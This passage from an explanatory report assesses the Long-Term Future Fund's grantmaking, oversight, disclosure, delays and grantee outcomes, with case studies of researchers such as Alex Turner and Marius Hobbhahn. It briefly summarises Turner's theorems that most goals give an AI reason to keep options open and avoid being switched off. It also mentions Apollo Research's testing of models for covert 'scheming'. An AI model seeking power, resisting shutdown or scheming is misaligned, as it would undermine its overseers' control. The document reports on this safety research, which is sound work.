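Of the three, only Hubinger's mentoring was a check on the research while it was under way. An hour a week is about 50 hours over a year of full-time work, which is enough to question a bad assumption or suggest something to read, but probably not to work through a long proof. The PhD was limited evidence because it was in distributed computing, and Gleave worried that Shimi's papers had only six citations between them. He didn't know the field well enough to judge the papers himself, so he relied mostly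 on Shimi's newer writing about AI.

Even so, Shimi had more support than Zhu had described for his three theorists. Zhu's write-ups mentioned no doctorate, regular mentor or plan to join an organization. The only safeguard they described was the promised assessment by MIRI.

The managers didn't provide much guidance themselves. According to one answer in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), another public question session, the fund rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants and gave only limited feedback to successful ones. Unlike a university student with a supervisor or an employee with a manager, an independent researcher might hear little from the funder between applications. The freedom that Hubinger wanted for proven researchers also makes it easier to spend a year on a bad idea.

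Light supervision might also attract the wrong people. In the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka worried about applicants who wanted an LTFF grant because they expected "less supervision" and thought they could get by without showing much progress. He usually aimed to pay about 30% less than industry, partly to discourage such applicants while still keeping talented people from leaving for companies. Lower pay may deter people who mainly want money, but it doesn't help sincere researchers whose work has gone wrong.

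Some research was too difficult for the managers to judge. In the same report, Habryka explained a grant of $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a mathematical theory of learning for use in alignment. MIRI was paying the other half of her stipend. Habryka had engaged relatively little with her main research agenda and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him in fairly simple terms. He relied on positive references and her contributions to other discussions, which suggested she understood the alignment problem deeply. He said he didn't much trust his predictions about what the work would achieve.

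Scientific funders often depend on references too, and Kosoy's case was stronger than most because MIRI was sharing the cost. The danger is that the referees come from the same small circle as the managers. Seth Baum, whose Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had applied to the fund, suggested in 2019 that it use peer review to bring in more kinds of expertise, and he offered to review some proposals himself. Peer review would have helped most with technical work like Kosoy's, if the reviewers came from outside that circle.

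### From long reports to a database

The April 2019 list drew more than 180 comments. One reader found it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed research. Others thought some of the criticism was so harsh that managers would stop explaining themselves. Habryka, who answered many of the comments without pay, later said he was quite happy with how the discussion had gone.

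Much of the argument was about the Harry Potter books. One critic saw no evidence that sets costing $43 each were a better buy than cheaper books about effective altruism or a free online talk, and doubted that olympiad winners needed help with reasoning. Habryka replied that he wanted to help the winners think better, not recruit them. He added that the organizers had read this book and were keen to give it away, and he didn't expect the same to be true of the alternatives.

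Another reader went through the comments and listed four grants, worth $138,000 in total, that several people still had doubts about: the books, the expansion of Metaculus, and two grants to people without a specific project. The doubts concerned value for money, vague plans and duplicated work, not whether anyone's alignment theory was correct. Readers can spot a weak argument for a book giveaway in a public discussion, but few donors could check a proof about what an AI system can represent.

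The reports were better at disclosing personal ties. Donors knew that Zhu had been in business with Srinivasan because Zhu told them. At first the fund expected every grant to have a public report. By 2021 it let grantees see what it planned to publish, made a few anonymous grants, and could refer people who wanted privacy to private donors. Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports, moved to a public database, and let grantees opt out of public reporting.

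Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. These grants were worth $1.41 million, about 11% of the money the managers recommended. The April 2023 report left them out of its list entirely, so donors couldn't see each grant's amount and purpose, which an anonymous entry would have shown.

Bergal defended both changes. The managers had more applications than they could handle, and writing reports took time away from deciding on them. Optional disclosure also brought in good applicants who, she thought, would not have applied otherwise. She accepted that the fund would contribute less to public knowledge, but thought the additional good grants were worth it. She had hoped that managers would keep writing reports voluntarily, but in hindsight she thought it obvious that they wouldn't without more encouragement from her.

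This argument has some merit, especially for applicants with good reasons for privacy. But withholding recipients' names undermines Habryka's case for letting managers vote on grants to people they knew. He had offered disclosure in exchange for that freedom, so that donors could see the ties and object to grants that looked biased. Larks had pointed out that the LTFF's donors depended on disclosure more than Open Philanthropy's, who were few and could ask for private details. For 11% of the money, donors could no longer see who the recipients were or whether a manager knew them.

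### Too many applications, too little time

Bergal gave up the detailed reports partly to save time, but the fund still couldn't keep up. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for a response. The average over the fund's history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited far longer. In September 2023 the fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. Bergal wrote that the fund had become significantly less reliable, especially after FTX collapsed, and apologized to the applicants affected.

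Some commenters thought the criticism unfair. One who had raised money for nonprofits guessed that 80% of foundations make applicants wait longer than two months. Another pointed out that the number of grants had grown about fivefold in one to two years. But an independent researcher has no salary to fall back on during the wait, and applicants straight from MATS needed a quick decision.

Under this pressure, managers also checked one another's work less. Bergal thought the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Asked in the 2023 session which grants were most controversial among the managers, one manager said, with some embarrassment, that they had hardly had time to discuss any.

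The LTFF had little time for each application. One manager estimated that it ran on about 1.5 full-time staff, or some 3,000 hours a year. If all of that time had gone to the 878 applications of 2022–23, and none to fundraising or administration, each would have had about three and a half hours. If the quarter or so that the managers rejected at a glance had taken no time, the rest would have had about four and a half hours each. In 2019 Habryka had thought that just checking a stranger took at least five hours.

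## What came of the grants?

Nuño Sempere did the outside evaluation of 2021, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, alone. Ozzie Gooen, the guest manager, who had received one of the April 2019 grants, suggested it. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for the recipients from November 2018 and April 2019, who had had at least two years to produce something. He deliberately kept the searches brief and consulted few other people.

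Sempere left five grants worth $195,000 unrated because of possible conflicts of interest. He sorted the other 23, worth $803,650, by how they had turned out:

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Amount | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
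| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Too little information to tell | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received about 41% of the money. The outcomes of six others are unknown. If all six failed, the success rate would stay at 48%, and if all six succeeded, it would rise to 74%. These six grants were also larger, at about $48,000 each, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

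Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate". His table gives a higher rate by number of grants and roughly that rate by money. He found the result disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. A success rate can't show whether it was, because hits-based giving depends on how large the best successes are.

The ratings also measure success against expectations, not the value of any research. Robert Miles's videos did better than expected because their average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere estimated that they cost roughly seven cents a view, but he didn't know whether they turned any viewers into researchers or donors. He rated a $50,000 grant for a community center in Moscow "as successful as expected", relying mostly on its organizer, who said the money had kept the center going until 2020, after which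 it supported itself.

The table is even less informative about independent alignment research, because the April 2019 round included only four grants for alignment theory, which can account for at most four of the 23 ratings. Sempere published his reasoning for just two grants, Miles's and the Moscow center's, partly to spare people whose projects had failed. But he reported that people with experience in the kind of work they proposed had done significantly better, which supports the managers' reliance on past work.

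### Alex Turner changed direction

Turner's career is a better test of Habryka's bet on how Turner works, because Turner has published his own assessment of each stage of his research. He received at least four grants, worth $310,000 in total. The largest appears in *Grants*, a list of past LTFF grants published by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the LTFF team launched in December 2023.

| Grant | Amount | Purpose | Turner's view in October 2024 |
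|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $30,000 | Impact measures and related theory | Had not yet mattered for advanced AI |
| September 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power | Proud of the mathematics, worried that it misleads |
| May 2021 | $30,000 | Avoiding side effects | Same as for impact measures |
| 2022 or 2023 | $220,000 | Shard theory and interpretability | Theory broadly correct, proud of a technique that followed |

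His impact measure, Attainable Utility Preservation, starts from the idea that an event matters when it changes what someone can achieve. The measure penalizes an AI during training for changing its own ability to pursue randomly generated goals. Turner first showed that this worked in tiny grid worlds, where an AI had to reach a goal without, for example, irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. In 2020 he showed that it also worked in a larger game. The AI learned to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns, although its training didn't explicitly penalize touching them.

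AI then developed in a way Turner hadn't expected. He had worried about a robot that would take an order to clean the floor too literally and smash vases to finish sooner. By 2024 he thought a robot built on a language model would understand what its owner wanted, though it might still break a vase by accident. He could imagine his method helping AI agents recognize when to consult a person before doing something drastic, but he added that simply asking them to might be enough.

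The second grant supported an attempt to prove that many different goals give an AI reason to seek power. Turner defined the power available in a situation *s* as:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent with goal *R* could collect from *s* onward, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A switched-off agent has few options, so its power is low. Turner and his co-authors proved that in many settings where an agent can be switched off, keeping options open is optimal for most goals.

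The proof appeared in a 2021 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The philosopher David Thorstad later examined, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, whether such results, including Turner's, bear on how dangerous AI is likely to be. Turner has his own doubts, because the theorems describe agents that perfectly maximize their reward, whereas training with rewards may produce a system that aims at something else. He sometimes fantasizes about retracting the paper so that it stops misleading people.

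At the end of 2022 he moved from theory to experiments, partly because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. In January 2023 he was studying a network trained to guide a simulated mouse through a maze to some cheese. When he subtracted the pattern of activity that the cheese produced inside the network, the mouse ignored the cheese. He and a team at MATS then applied the idea to a language model. They subtracted the model's internal activity for "Hate" from its activity for "Love" and added the result while the model was generating text, which made the text more positive.

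These "steering vectors" inspired dozens of follow-up papers, though Turner and a colleague later tried and failed to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini with them. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he worked there on training models to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about what the user believes. This made several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, harder to manipulate.

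Habryka's 2019 judgment has held up well. He doubted that impact measures would lead to much, and Turner now largely agrees. He also expected Turner to learn quickly and respond to criticism, and Turner's most influential work came after he abandoned his original approach. But that change took more than three years, and the grant that best fits the steering work was seven times the size of the first. Turner's success is therefore weak evidence for what a single $30,000 grant can do.

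### John Wentworth stayed with his idea

Wentworth has kept working on natural abstraction, the subject of his $35,000 grant in 2021 and his $200,000 grant in 2024. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) explains the idea with a box of gas. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about where each one is going. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help predict what the gas will do. A human, an alien and a superintelligent AI would therefore all do best to track the same few quantities.

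His main result generalizes this. A "natural latent" is information that someone could recover from many separate parts of a system, as with the temperature of a gas, and that accounts for everything those parts reveal about one another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that if two agents make identical predictions, and one agent's concepts meet these two conditions, that agent can be sure its concepts translate into the other's, even if the other uses different ones. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee this.

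That is mathematical progress, but it leaves much of the original question open. Wentworth listed several things his theory doesn't yet explain, including how minds should represent this information and which laws connect the quantities it picks out. He also wants to train different neural networks on real-world data and see whether they learn the same concepts, though he described this work as much less developed than the theory. It is the closest thing in his plan to a direct test of the hypothesis, and the 2021 grant was for building tools to test it.

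A reader of the 2025 update doubted that natural latents were much progress. The reader thought Wentworth had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory, and had lumped together very different things, such as a particular object and the category "tree". The reader also thought that concepts like love and humor might depend on having a human mind, which would be a serious problem for a plan to find human values among an AI's own concepts. The reader hadn't followed the work closely since mid-2024, but the objection about human values doesn't depend on the details of the later proofs.

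### Marius Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

The fund's most visible success among researchers is Marius Hobbhahn, who in 2022 received a nine-month stipend of $30,103 for independent safety research alongside a PhD in machine learning at Tübingen. He later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. According to the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, OpenAI and Anthropic have included Apollo's results in the safety documentation for models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026 he was still publishing on how to test for scheming.

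The grantmakers counted this as an outcome of the stipend, writing in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* that he had published several new papers with leading researchers and then founded Apollo. The order of events is right, but the stipend was one of several things that helped him. He had already written good posts on the Alignment Forum and won a place in a selective German scholarship program, and he also trained at MATS. Apollo needed far more money than the LTFF had given him. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700, more than 70 times the stipend, after earlier support in June 2023.

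Hobbhahn and Turner were PhD students when the fund first supported them. Of the three best-known grantees here, only Wentworth fits the usual picture of an independent researcher with no institution.

### Less visible work

Tegan McCaslin used her first two grants to write a report comparing the brains of birds and primates, and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning as ways of producing intelligence. Daniel Eth, who assessed her third application in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, thought her questions were important and her methods mostly sound, but that she had too few data points for strong conclusions. He also thought her research had received less attention than it deserved, partly because she worked alone, without an organization to circulate it. He suggested that she post more unfinished work on the forums.

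The fund also renewed a 2019 grant to an anonymous PhD student at Oxford. By then he had a paper at NeurIPS and was joint first author of another in *Science*, on government measures against COVID-19. Adam Gleave was impressed but saw no clear way for any of this work to improve AI safety. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that the student wouldn't turn to more relevant work within three years, and said he would regret the grant if that happened.

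The three theorists Alex Zhu backed in 2019, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, are harder to assess. Sempere published no verdict on any of them, and none appears among the past grants that the AI Risk Mitigation Fund chose to display. Adam Shimi, the theorist Gleave backed in 2021, doesn't appear there either. None of this is evidence that they failed. Sempere at first took a lack of search results as a bad sign, but when he followed up with some grantees, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

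### Renewals and favorites

A second or third grant shows that a manager still thought well of the recipient, but the managers didn't always review renewals closely. Habryka had planned to do so, but he did little of that review for Turner's third grant because he had examined the previous two applications in detail. He relied on his good impression of Turner's research since then and on other researchers who had found it valuable. He set a low bar when he recommended another $80,000 for David Manheim and a group of collaborators, writing that he had seen no evidence against his earlier view of Manheim.

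Other renewals involved more work. Eth had read one of McCaslin's reports and skimmed the other. Habryka discussed a later application with Wentworth in a public conversation, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, so that others could learn about the research too.

When Asya Bergal stepped down in 2023, she named seven public grantees that stood out to her as great: Manifold Markets (a forecasting site), AXRP (a podcast about AI risk), Robert Miles, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, Vanessa Kosoy, and MATS. Only Kosoy was an independent alignment researcher. Bergal was choosing examples from memory and wasn't comparing types of grant, but her list gives no reason to think that the fund's best results came mainly from people doing research alone.

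### What would have happened without the money?

Even a successful grant may have changed little. For example, Turner said in his application for his first grant, quoted in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), that he had designed his impact measure the previous summer. The grant gave him more time for alignment research, but he already had the idea.

For some later grants, there is better evidence of the alternative than the 2019 commenter's guess that other donors would have missed them:

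- David Reber asked the fund for less after another source gave him money.
- The managers thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably want to support Krueger's laboratory too. They arranged for the first $120,000 of anything it gave him to come back to the LTFF.
- Amon Elders had missed the deadlines for the few other sources of PhD funding open to him. Waiting for the next round would have delayed him by a year.

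Elders's case is the strongest of the three, but even there the grant may only have led to an earlier start, which Gleave thought was true of most such grants.

The managers sometimes asked participants directly. Before giving $85,000 to AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out alignment research, Habryka surveyed some past participants and spoke to others who had since done promising work. Some reported very large benefits. As far as he could tell, everyone he contacted thought the camp had been at worst slightly less useful than what they would otherwise have done. He took this as a sign that the camp was unlikely to do much harm. But he had sought out some of the most successful alumni, and people are poor judges of what they would have done without the camp.

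A firmer test would follow applicants who narrowly missed the funding bar and compare them with those who narrowly cleared it. The fund scored its applications, so it could identify both groups. Outsiders would find this harder, partly because some grantees opted out of public reporting.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Some donors wanted a much more thorough accounting. A $100,000 grant for a video game prompted a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Review of past grants*, in which one commenter replied that nobody could offer it. The commenter wrote that no analysis of work on the long-term future was as rigorous as GiveWell's, and that donors who needed that much rigor should give to global health instead.

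Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) looked mainly at how the fund's managers chose grants. It concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. It found no clearly better option for donors in the same field. Giving What We Can also wanted faster decisions and better records of the managers' reasoning. Based on this evaluation, it recommended the LTFF and allocated it half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks.

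Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organization it evaluated that year, including planning and correspondence. That was enough time to judge whether the LTFF had a sensible process, but not to trace what hundreds of grantees had achieved.

*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed a new assessment of the LTFF among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but the fund closed before that assessment took place. Giving What We Can has since decided that the 2023 result doesn't carry over to TAIF, which has different managers and a somewhat different remit, and expects to evaluate TAIF in early 2027.
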